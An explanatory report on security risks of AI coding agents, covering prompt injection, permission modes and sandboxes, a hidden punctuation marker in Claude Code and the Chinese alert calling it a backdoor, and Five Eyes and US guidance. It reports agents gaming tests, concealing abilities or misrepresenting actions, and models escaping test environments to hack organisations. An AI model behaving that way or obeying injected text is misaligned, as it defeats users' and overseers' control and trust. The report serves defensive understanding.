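# Security risks of AI coding agents: government backdoor alerts and the dangers of broad system access

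## What is an AI coding agent, and what can it reach?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out software work by calling tools over many steps. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs commands until the job looks finished. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They commonly run on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. In July 2026, a Chinese government vulnerability database warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that bypasses a system's normal protections. Agencies in other countries have warned about coding agents in general. How serious such warnings are depends a good deal on what an agent can reach, which follows from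 how it works.

### The working loop

An AI coding agent has two main parts, a model and a client. The model, which usually runs on a company's servers, only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The client is software on the user's machine that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the sequence for the command-line version of Codex:

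1. The client assembles the context, meaning all the text the model gets at a given step. For Codex this includes OpenAI's instructions for the particular model, a list of the tools it may call, a description of what the agent may do without asking, the developer's standing instructions, the current folder and, at the end, the request.
2. The client sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
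3. The client runs that command on the developer's machine.
4. The client adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole text back, and the model returns another tool call or a final message.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls this way. Each new context begins with the old one, so the model receives everything the agent has read again at every later step, until the text grows too long and the client replaces it with a shorter version. File contents and command output are also part of the same sequence of text as the developer's request. Codex labels each item by role to indicate how much weight it should have, but the labels can't guarantee how the model will treat the text. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction.

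When an agent reads a file, its client sends the contents to whoever runs the model as part of the next request. Blocking internet access for the agent's commands doesn't prevent this, because the client makes that request itself. The recipient may not be OpenAI, since Bolin explains that users can point Codex at any server that offers the same interface.

Autocomplete, the older kind of AI coding tool, proposes the next few lines in the file on screen, and the developer accepts them or keeps typing. Accepting a bad suggestion can still do harm, but the tool itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that handles a request to fix failing tests in six steps: it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent runs code twice and changes it once, possibly before the developer has looked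 at anything.

### What surrounds the model

Several pieces of text and software feed into the loop, and most of the attacks and accidents in later sections involve one of them.

The *system prompt* is the part of the context that the client supplies and the user normally doesn't see. An *instruction file* is a file in the project that contains instructions for how the agent should work there. At the start of a session, Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md (a name other agents use) and loads it. These files are stored with the code, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project may also download the stranger's instructions.

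A *hook* is a command that the client runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session, without a request from the model. An *MCP server* is a program that gives the agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's examples are design documents in Google Drive and tickets in Jira. The agent's own restrictions may not cover MCP servers. According to Bolin, Codex does not sandbox them, so they must enforce their own limits. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

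*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to another system. Anyone who has a copy can usually act as the owner.

Makers restrain agents mainly with permission prompts and sandboxes. A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary on which files and network addresses a process can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Most products also have a *full-permission mode*, in which the agent acts without permission prompts. In Claude Code the switch is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and in Codex the equivalent, nicknamed `--yolo`, also removes the sandbox. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot has a level called "Bypass approvals", which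 the company's *Explore Agentic Development* describes as stepping back from step-by-step oversight.

### What the defaults allow

Few users change every setting, so the defaults matter, and they have changed during 2026. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command unless the user had chosen otherwise. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode instead. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky, so the user sees far fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists many actions that the classifier blocks, including downloading a script and running it at once, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The same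 page warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on. Users who prefer the older behaviour can select Manual mode, which requires their approval before the file tools access anything outside the project folder. Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a prompt, and a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

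Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, it can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the workspace (the folder where it was started) and can't use the internet unless the user allows it. The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts. Codex requests approval when it needs more access. Web search is an exception to the internet restriction. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it stays on by default and draws on an index that OpenAI maintains, so text from the web still enters the context. OpenAI advises users to treat this text as untrusted.

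Cursor combines these methods. According to its documentation, Cursor 3.6 and later by default runs commands that are on an approved list, runs other commands in a sandbox where possible, and leaves the remainder to a classifier. The agent can also read files outside the workspace without approval.

The products differ most in write and network access, while all of them allow fairly broad read access. Even with Claude Code's sandbox switched on, commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, according to Anthropic's documentation. The sandbox therefore protects files outside the project from being changed much more than from being read.

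### One laptop, one task

A developer with an ordinary laptop might ask an agent to fix a failing test in a web application. The laptop holds this project and a few others, keys for logging in to servers, tokens for a cloud provider, and a browser with open sessions. Wiesen says that Codex without its sandbox "can do everything the user can do", and the same is true of any program that runs under the user's account. The table compares that access with what the task needs.

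| On the laptop | What a program running as the developer can do | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests of this project | Read, change, delete | Yes |
| Other projects and personal documents | Read, change, delete | No |
| SSH keys, which open servers and code repositories | Copy them, or log in with them | No, unless the agent also uploads the fix |
| Cloud tokens, in files or in the shell's environment | Read them, and do whatever the token permits in the cloud account | Rarely |
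| `.env` files, where projects keep passwords and settings | Read, change | Sometimes, for a test setting |
| Browser data: history, cookies, saved passwords | Copy the files; encryption protects some of the contents, to a degree that varies by system | No |
| Shell startup files | Add commands that run whenever a terminal opens | No |
| Network | Download packages, upload any readable file | At most a package registry |

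The table shows the reach of an unrestricted agent, and the defaults above reduce it. In Codex's default mode, the agent could not edit the startup files or upload anything by running a command. But according to the third-party guide *Claude Code Sandboxing*, the default policy of Claude Code's sandbox leaves SSH keys and the usual Amazon cloud credentials file readable, and commands inherit any tokens in the environment.

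Different kinds of access are also more dangerous together. An agent can do only limited harm if it can read a key but not send it anywhere, or if it has a network connection but nothing worth sending. Anthropic similarly argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits it could tamper with the system until it had network access.

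The task needs one folder, a test runner and possibly one website. Giving a program only the rights its task needs is called *least privilege*, and tools for it exist. OpenAI's *Permissions* has an example profile that lets commands write in the project, blocks them from the `.env` files and allows access only to named internet domains. But someone has to know the needs in advance. Wiesen's team considered AppContainer, a strong isolation system built into Windows, and rejected it because it suits programs whose exact access needs are known up front. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model calls for. A test may be failing because of a missing package or an expired token, and the developer often learns this only when the agent finds the cause.

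Running the agent in a remote session limits what it can reach more than any setting on the laptop does. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to run the agent on isolated machines that they manage, which don't contain the developer's browser data or other projects. According to Anthropic's security documentation, the GitHub credentials never enter the machine where its agent works. A relay outside that machine attaches them to the traffic.

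### What the agent adds to the attack surface

The *attack surface* of a system is all the points where an outsider can influence it or take something from it. A developer's laptop already had a large attack surface before agents existed. Software packages can carry harmful code that runs during installation, build scripts can have flaws, and people can talk a developer into pasting a dangerous command. Anthropic says its sandbox is meant to contain these three dangers as well as prompt injection, which is the only one of the four that requires a model.

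Any malicious package could already read the SSH keys on a developer's disk, but a coding agent adds more routes to them. Any text the agent reads could carry instructions, including a web page, a bug report or a comment in someone else's code. Its instruction files, hooks and MCP servers give attackers new places to hide malicious instructions or code, although development tools have long had files that run commands automatically. The client itself is another route, because it is a program with wide access and a standing connection to a company's servers.

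The agent also increases exposure to some older attack routes. A developer installing a package by hand might stop at an unfamiliar name, but an agent may install several packages during a task that nobody is watching. Permission rules help less than one would expect because they only check the text of a command before it runs. *Claude Code Sandboxing* explains that a rule permitting `npm install`, the usual command for adding JavaScript packages, cannot stop a script that one of those packages launches during installation.

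### Three sources of harm

Suppose the `.env` file from the example ends up on a server where it does not belong. There are three quite different explanations.

The maker of the tool may have built the client to collect it. Companies that ship coding agents write the client, its updates and its system prompt, and users see little of any of them. Thereallo's *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* showed a milder case than the example, in which version 2.1.196 of the client could silently alter punctuation in its system prompt to record facts about the user's setup. Permission prompts and command sandboxes offer little protection because they restrict what the model asks for, and the client runs outside them. On Windows, for instance, Codex's main program runs as the ordinary user and confines only the commands it launches. A user can run the whole client in a container, as Anthropic's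 documentation describes, but the client still needs its connection to the model.

An outside attacker may have planted an instruction in something the agent read, or harmful code in something it ran. The maker and the user are then both victims, and the defence is to control what the agent reads and runs, and what it can do under an attacker's influence.

Or the agent may have made a mistake, such as committing the `.env` file to a public repository along with the fix. A filter that looks for malicious text would miss this because there is no such text to find, but a rule against publishing `.env` files would work as well as it does against an attacker.

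Claude Code's auto mode shows how these overlap. Its classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request and actions that hostile content appears to have prompted, so one mechanism covers both error and attack. It cannot protect against the maker, who supplies the classifier. Some cases are mixed, such as when a criminal tampers with an official update. The update comes through the maker's channel, but it makes more sense to treat the case as an attack because the intent is an outsider's.

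Criminals also use coding agents to break into other people's systems. This is a different problem because the person running the agent wants the harm and chooses the permissions. Limits on what an agent can reach on its user's laptop therefore don't protect the victim, who may never have installed an agent.

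## What did China's alert about Claude Code allege, and what did the code do?

On 8 July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) warned that Claude Code contained a "security backdoor" that could send information about users to Anthropic without their consent. The NVDB is a cybersecurity platform under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) gives its formal English name as the Common Network-product Vulnerability DataBase. About a week before the alert, an Anthropic engineer had confirmed that Claude Code contained hidden code that marked some requests. The mark recorded a few facts about how the user connected, but it did not give anyone access to the user's computer.

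### The alert

The NVDB said it had "detected that the AI coding tool Claude Code contains security backdoor risks", according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Reuters reported that the NVDB traced the risk to a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that these versions date from April to late June and that Anthropic had released newer ones by the time of the alert.

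The NVDB told organisations and users to check their systems at once, and to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also advised them to control outside connections more tightly and monitor network traffic more closely. By recommending an upgrade as an alternative to uninstalling, the NVDB treated newer versions of the same American product as safe, at least in this respect.

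### How the marker worked

Thereallo, the pseudonymous web developer whose analysis appeared on 30 June, had examined an installed copy of Claude Code version 2.1.196 that carried Anthropic's digital signature. One function writes the sentence in the system prompt that tells the model the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo found that this function could swap the apostrophe for a near-identical character and change the hyphens in the date to slashes. The sentence still gave the correct date, but its punctuation carried a second message. Hiding information in something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

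The function depended on `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a setting that holds the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. Most users never change it. Companies use it to send their staff's requests through a gateway, a server that can handle logins, budgets and record-keeping. Anthropic's documentation describes this use, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026). People who buy access to Claude from an unauthorised reseller may use the same setting to reach the reseller's server.

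The code that Thereallo published works as follows:

1. If the setting is empty or points to api.anthropic.com, the client writes the ordinary sentence and skips the remaining steps.
2. Otherwise, the client compares the hostname (the server's name within the address) with a built-in list of domains. A hostname matches if it equals an entry or is a subdomain of one.
3. The client looks for any of 11 keywords anywhere in the hostname. They include "deepseek", "moonshot", "minimax" and "zhipu", all names of Chinese AI companies.
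4. The client tests whether the computer's time zone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, both of which are in mainland China.
5. The client picks the apostrophe according to the two hostname tests, and uses slashes in the date if the time zone matched.

A second developer read the code independently. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries on the domain list. Some belong to large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, and others to services that appear to relay or resell access to Claude. The first entry is "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched.

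The client encoded both lists so that they were not readable as plain text. It combined each character's numeric code with the number 91 using an operation called XOR, then wrote the result in base64, a common way of representing data as text. The XOR step turns "cn" into "85", and repeating it turns "85" back into "cn". Someone who reads the code can therefore decode the lists, but a search of the program for "baidu" would find nothing.

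The apostrophe had four possible forms:

| Hostname matched | Character after "Today" | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Ordinary apostrophe | U+0027 |
| Domain list only | Right single quotation mark | U+2019 |
| Keyword list only | Modifier letter apostrophe | U+02BC |
| Both lists | Modifier letter prime | U+02B9 |

Each could appear with hyphens or slashes, so the sentence had 4 × 2 = 8 possible states, enough to carry three bits of information, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. One of the eight states is identical to the ordinary sentence. A server that received it could not distinguish a user with no special address from a user outside China whose gateway matched neither list.

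### Three requests worked through

If a developer in Shanghai leaves the base URL unset, the client stops at the first step, before checking the time zone, and writes "Today's date is 2026-06-30." with an ordinary apostrophe. The same would happen if the developer reached Anthropic's own address through a VPN, a common way around the company's block on China. Schmalbach found that the code does not look up the user's public network address or check for VPN software. Headlines about Claude Code flagging Chinese users were therefore too broad, because the code did not mark users in China who connected to Anthropic's own address.

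If the base URL points to api.moonshot.ai and the time zone is Asia/Shanghai, the client writes "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." It uses U+02B9 as the apostrophe because moonshot.ai is on the list and the hostname contains "moonshot", and it writes the date with slashes because of the time zone.

In the third case, the address is an unlisted relay with "deepseek" in its hostname, and the computer is set to UTC. Only the keyword test succeeds, so the client uses U+02BC as the apostrophe and keeps the hyphens in "Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30." Schmalbach ran a reconstruction of the code and got the same sentence for api.deepseek.com with a Berlin time zone. DeepSeek's main address was evidently not on the domain list and matched only by keyword.

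The code could also mark people with no connection to a Chinese AI company. If a European manufacturer's Shanghai office used the manufacturer's own gateway, the date would have slashes, though the apostrophe would stay ordinary. The keyword test would also match a hostname that a researcher had chosen for testing DeepSeek's models.

A marked request went first to the server named in the base URL, not to Anthropic. If that server resold access to Claude, it would normally forward the request, and Anthropic could read the mark. But a company running its own model there, such as Moonshot, would have no reason to forward the request and might have been the only recipient. Schmalbach captured no live traffic and so did not claim that every gateway forwarded the mark.

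### From the April release to Anthropic's reply

Schmalbach found the marker in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates 2.1.90 to 1 April and 2.1.91 to 2 April. The entry for 2.1.91 lists changes as small as a keyboard fix for certain terminals but doesn't mention the marker.

Anthropic was in a dispute with Chinese AI companies at the time. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic said these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

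According to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026), Anthropic made a larger accusation in a 10 June letter to the US Senate Banking Committee, saying that operators affiliated with Alibaba's Qwen AI lab had used roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April. The Next Web says Alibaba denied this. Three days later, Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, wrote that Alibaba had not commented. Belanger also cites a February study by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found that most Chinese models showed substantial evidence of distillation and that one Qwen model sometimes called itself Claude. Their finding makes distillation of Claude more plausible, but it can't show who ran the accounts.

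The marker became public on 30 June. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits Reddit user LegitMichel777 with the first report, while other outlets credit Thereallo. Security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). There is little doubt about what the client did, because several people read the code and reached the same result.

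Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, soon responded on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time. The first release with the code came slightly after March, so he may have been referring to the start of the work. The marker shipped ten weeks before a US government order of 12 June that suspended foreigners' access to some Anthropic models, though Malwarebytes suggested the two might be linked.

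Shihipar promised that the code would be "fully rolled back in tomorrow's release", but reports differ on which release this was. Agentpedia names version 2.1.197 and dates it to the early hours of 1 July, while Penligent mentions only a release expected on 1 July. *Claude Code v2.1.197 to v2.1.198 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026), which summarises the official changelog, dates 2.1.197 to 30 June and 2.1.198 to 1 July. On those dates, a 1 July release would be 2.1.198, though a time zone difference could explain Agentpedia's date.

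Anthropic never listed the marker's removal, so the changelog doesn't show which of the two versions dropped it. Anthropic's release page, *v2.1.198*, has more than 30 entries, none about the marker, and Anthropic's summary of that week's releases doesn't mention it either. Version 2.1.197 fits the evidence best. The NVDB's range ends just before it, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an outside comparison of the 2.1.197 and 2.1.198 packages, lists no such change. If Shihipar's timetable held, the code was gone by 1 July in either case, a week before the NVDB told users to upgrade.

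Alibaba acted before the NVDB. On 3 July, news outlets reported that it would ban employees from using Claude Code from 10 July. According to The Next Web, its internal notice cited "back-door risks" and listed the tool as high-risk software. The company recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, instead. Alibaba may have had another reason. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that the company could face legal and compliance risks if caught breaking Anthropic's terms. Code that secretly detects Chinese users makes getting caught more likely, so the ban would have made sense for Alibaba even if the marker posed no danger to its computers.

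Chow reports that Anthropic's main response to the alert was that users in China were never supposed to have Claude Code. The company does block China, so the response is relevant to whether those users had a right to the service. It doesn't address why the company hid the check, or why the check also ran for customers elsewhere who used a gateway.

### Comparing the alert with the code

The NVDB was right about several facts and overstated others. The table sets its claims against the published code.

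| What the NVDB alleged | What the code shows |
|---|---|
| Versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 are affected | Schmalbach's checks found the marker in the first and last of these, and not in 2.1.90 |
| A built-in monitoring mechanism | Yes, but it ran only with a custom base URL |
| It can send users' location | It sends one bit, showing whether the time zone is one of two in mainland China |
| It can send identity-related identifiers | The marker contains none |
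| The data goes to remote servers | It goes to the configured gateway, and to Anthropic only if the gateway forwards it |
| Users did not consent | The client gave no notice of the marker and Anthropic left it out of the release notes |
| A backdoor that poses a severe threat | The marker gives no means of entering or controlling the machine |

The claim about identifiers is the hardest to assess, because press accounts of the alert don't specify which ones the NVDB meant. The marker alone can't identify anyone, since its three bits only sort users into eight groups. But the code that Thereallo published places the date sentence in the same block of context as the user's email address, when the client has one. The address is in plain text and isn't part of the marker, but a server that received both could link the marker to a person. If the NVDB meant this, its claim has some basis.

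The location claim is also weaker than it sounds. Anyone can change a computer's time zone setting, and Asia/Shanghai covers most of China. A computer's network address usually reveals more about its location. But if a user connected through a gateway, Anthropic would see the gateway's address instead of the user's, and the marker restored a little of the lost information.

### Backdoor, spyware, telemetry or abuse detection?

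A backdoor gives someone hidden access or control. Penligent checked the marker for the usual signs of one and found no evidence of an authentication bypass, a remote shell, extra privileges, file collection or credential theft. The marker only added information to requests the client was sending anyway, so nobody could use it to send a command back. It also differs from the backdoors that researchers have trained into models, where a hidden cue changes the model's behaviour.

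The marker showed that Anthropic was willing to put a concealed function in the Claude Code client and leave it out of the release notes. That is a good reason to trust the client less, but it doesn't make the function a backdoor. People who call it one point to where the code was. LegitMichel777 argued that because Claude Code has full access to files and the shell, covert behaviour in the client could lead to remote control or data theft. Anthropic could do great harm through a client update, but it had that power before April and still has it, because the power comes from the program's permissions rather than the marker.

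"Spyware" comes closer, because the term usually means software that secretly gathers information about a user and passes it to someone else, and the marker did so on a very small scale. ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) repeated the label from the developer who raised the alarm, and Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) used the softer "spyware-like". But the published code did not read documents, messages or keystrokes, and it did nothing on most installations. Schmalbach declined to call it proven spyware and preferred "covert route fingerprinting". Thereallo also wrote that it was "not a malicious feature", but considered it a strange choice for a tool that depends on trust.

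The marker is best described as undisclosed telemetry, which is data about a user or machine that a program sends out without its maker having told the user. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's privacy policy does cover this kind of data. But a user could have read the policy and still not known that the client was checking their gateway against a list of Chinese companies and encoding the result in punctuation.

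Claude Code also has ordinary telemetry, which Anthropic documents and users can turn off with the `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` setting. Penligent found no public answer on whether that setting also stopped the marker. The functions that Thereallo published don't check the setting, so it probably didn't affect the marker. An administrator who had turned telemetry off would have had little reason to suspect that the system prompt contained additional information.

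The code can be both "undisclosed telemetry" and legitimate abuse detection, since the latter describes its purpose. Anthropic has a problem with resale. Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that unauthorised sellers offered subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. The figures for the alleged Alibaba campaign work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account, or some 16 a day over ten weeks, which is not unusual for a developer. Checking each account separately might therefore reveal little, but a routing signal shared by thousands of accounts could connect them.

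However, the marker was better suited to detecting resale than distillation, because it appears only in requests that Claude Code writes. A laboratory that queried Claude from its own program would never send the marker, though it might be caught if it ran Claude Code in bulk or collected the conversations of a reseller's customers.

The main argument for secrecy is that abusers avoid checks they know about. Thereallo lists several easy ways around this one, including a new hostname, a different time zone and a modified copy of the program. A gateway could also replace the odd apostrophe before forwarding the request. The marker could therefore work only while it stayed secret, which it did for almost three months. It may have caught careless resellers in that time.

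Critics reply that Anthropic had other options. Schmalbach suggests that it could have blocked unsupported gateways or told users in general terms that prompts may include routing information. Thereallo would have accepted a documented data field. Penligent seems right that customers expect an online service to keep its server-side fraud checks confidential, but that a program running with a developer's permissions shouldn't disguise what it sends. Secrecy in the client also harms honest customers, who can't review or block data they don't know about. An expert abuser could find and remove the code, while companies with ordinary gateways would still be classified.

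The label also affects what users should do. If the code were a backdoor in the strict sense, users would have to treat every affected computer as possibly compromised, which could involve replacing passwords and keys and searching for intruders. Nothing in the published code calls for that. If the code is undisclosed telemetry, an update removes the marker, and a company may also want to record what its agents' clients send. Huorong Security, a Chinese security firm, said the marker also raised questions about rules on moving data across borders. A Chinese company might have to consider those rules even though the data amounted to three bits.

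### What happened on the server

Code on a user's machine shows what the client put into a request, but not what Anthropic did with it. The company's servers may have read the mark on every request, on a sample or on none. They may have stored it with the account, or used it to decide which accounts to investigate or close. Shihipar's explanation suggests that the team at least meant to use it against resellers and distillation, but does not cover how long the company kept the results or whether anyone lost access because of them.

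Outsiders could test this only in part. Someone could have sent matching requests from two accounts, one with the mark and one without, and watched for differences in treatment. A ban on only the marked account would have been suggestive. The absence of a ban would have proved little, because Anthropic might have been collecting data without acting on it. The company has since withdrawn the code and says it uses other measures, so running the test now would reveal nothing about April to June. Reliable answers would have to come from server records or an explanation by Anthropic.

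Anthropic has given only a brief explanation. Tu (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应*, observed that Shihipar neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why the company had kept the check quiet. Malwarebytes and Penligent both noted the lack of a detailed post-mortem, and Penligent also pointed to the lack of information on server processing and data retention. McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, reported that on 10 July Anthropic still described the marker as an anti-abuse experiment and not a backdoor. Neither Anthropic nor the NVDB appears to have published anything more about the marker since then.

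## What else have security agencies warned about coding agents?

China's alert was about one hidden function in one product, but most other official warnings cover agents in general. They focus more on what an agent may do with its access, or what an attacker may make it do, than on what its maker has put into the client. The broadest advises organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what developers now use coding agents for.

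### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. CISA also issued an alert on 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), but it advises potential victims of intruders who use agents to attack networks.

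The guidance doesn't name any coding agents, and its examples come from procurement, customer support and IT maintenance. But it defines agentic AI as a language model combined with tools, outside data, memory and planning, which describes Claude Code or Codex well.

Its introduction says organisations should adopt agents with security in mind, never grant them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By default, the main coding agents can read most of the user's files, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on access. The advice on tasks is difficult to apply to commercial programming, because many companies regard their source code as sensitive.

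The conclusion is milder. It recommends introducing agents in stages, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that harder tasks may follow. The deployment section likewise recommends increasing an agent's access and independence step by step, and reversing the process after failures. CDO Magazine used the milder version in its summary, writing that organisations should begin with low-risk uses as they scale up. A manager could therefore cite the same document to support either a ban on agents in important projects or a gradual rollout. The stricter and milder passages are easiest to reconcile as advice for the present, since the document bases its caution on the immaturity of security practices, tests and standards.

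### Five kinds of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the dangers into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and illustrate each with one invented scenario.

In the privilege scenario, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's rights, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

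The guidance also has smaller examples of excessive privilege. A calendar bot can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An email assistant can write to any inbox. An update agent, meant to install security patches, can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group that should control such actions. A coding agent is most like the update agent, because it can often write to far more files than its task needs.

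Under design and configuration, the paper describes a support agent that checks its authorisation only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the old result still lets the agent use account-management functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A list of pre-approved commands, such as the one in Cursor, can become outdated in the same way. For example, a developer may approve a harmless test command that becomes harmful after someone changes the test files.

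Behaviour risks include harm that an agent causes without any attacker being involved. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because updates cause reboots. This is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A coding agent could do the same by weakening a test so that its code passes. The agencies add that some AI systems have concealed their abilities or misrepresented their actions, but cite no experiments to support this.

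Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and other software. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, and agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. One agent's error can also spread to others that accept its output as true. Developers face these risks when they add MCP servers or let one agent delegate work to other agents.

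Agents make accountability harder because they can act differently on identical prompts, and because long sessions produce logs that few people could read. The agencies recommend recording tool use and keeping agents from writing to the logs. An unrestricted agent on a developer's laptop doesn't meet the second recommendation, since it can edit any log that the developer can.

### Who should approve what

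Under the guidance, the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

The guidance also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier, follows this suggestion more closely than it follows the advice on human consent. To follow the guidance strictly, a company would have to add human approval for the most damaging actions.

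The guidance contains no incident counts or test results, and it acknowledges that knowledge of threats to agents is still developing. It also warns that existing security tests can give different results after small changes in wording. The lack of data matters little for the advice to limit access, because restricting a program's rights reduces the damage whether it fails often or rarely. It matters more for the advice to keep to low-risk tasks, because whether an agent is worth using on an important project depends on how often it causes harm and how much work it saves, and the guidance estimates neither.

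### The US guidance of October 2026

In mid-October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In news coverage, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) presented it as guidance on sandboxes for testing models, while *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presented it as guidance on responding to incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI, so it doesn't imply that a system is cleverer than people. An SI agent is any model with software that lets it use tools at its own discretion, which includes coding agents.

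According to Johnson, the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson also reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible, though this is a guess about undetected cases. The incidents the companies acknowledged are a firmer basis for a warning than the invented scenarios in the Five Eyes guidance.

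The document has ten voluntary practices in five stages:

1. **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
2. **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
3. **Respond:** keep and analyse evidence, then shut down the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes.
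5. **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these for "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby breaches the policies or controls that define its task or keep it under human oversight. According to a footnote, actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that publishes a `.env` file by mistake, against its operator's rules, could therefore cause a control incident, whereas uploading the same file because of instructions on a web page would be the result of an ordinary attack.

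The NSA's press release of 20 October blurs the distinction between attacks and malfunctions. It describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026), which also covers actions caused by prompt injection. A company that counts incidents would do better to use the definition in the guidance, because attacks and malfunctions need different remedies and should be counted separately.

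### What applies to an ordinary developer

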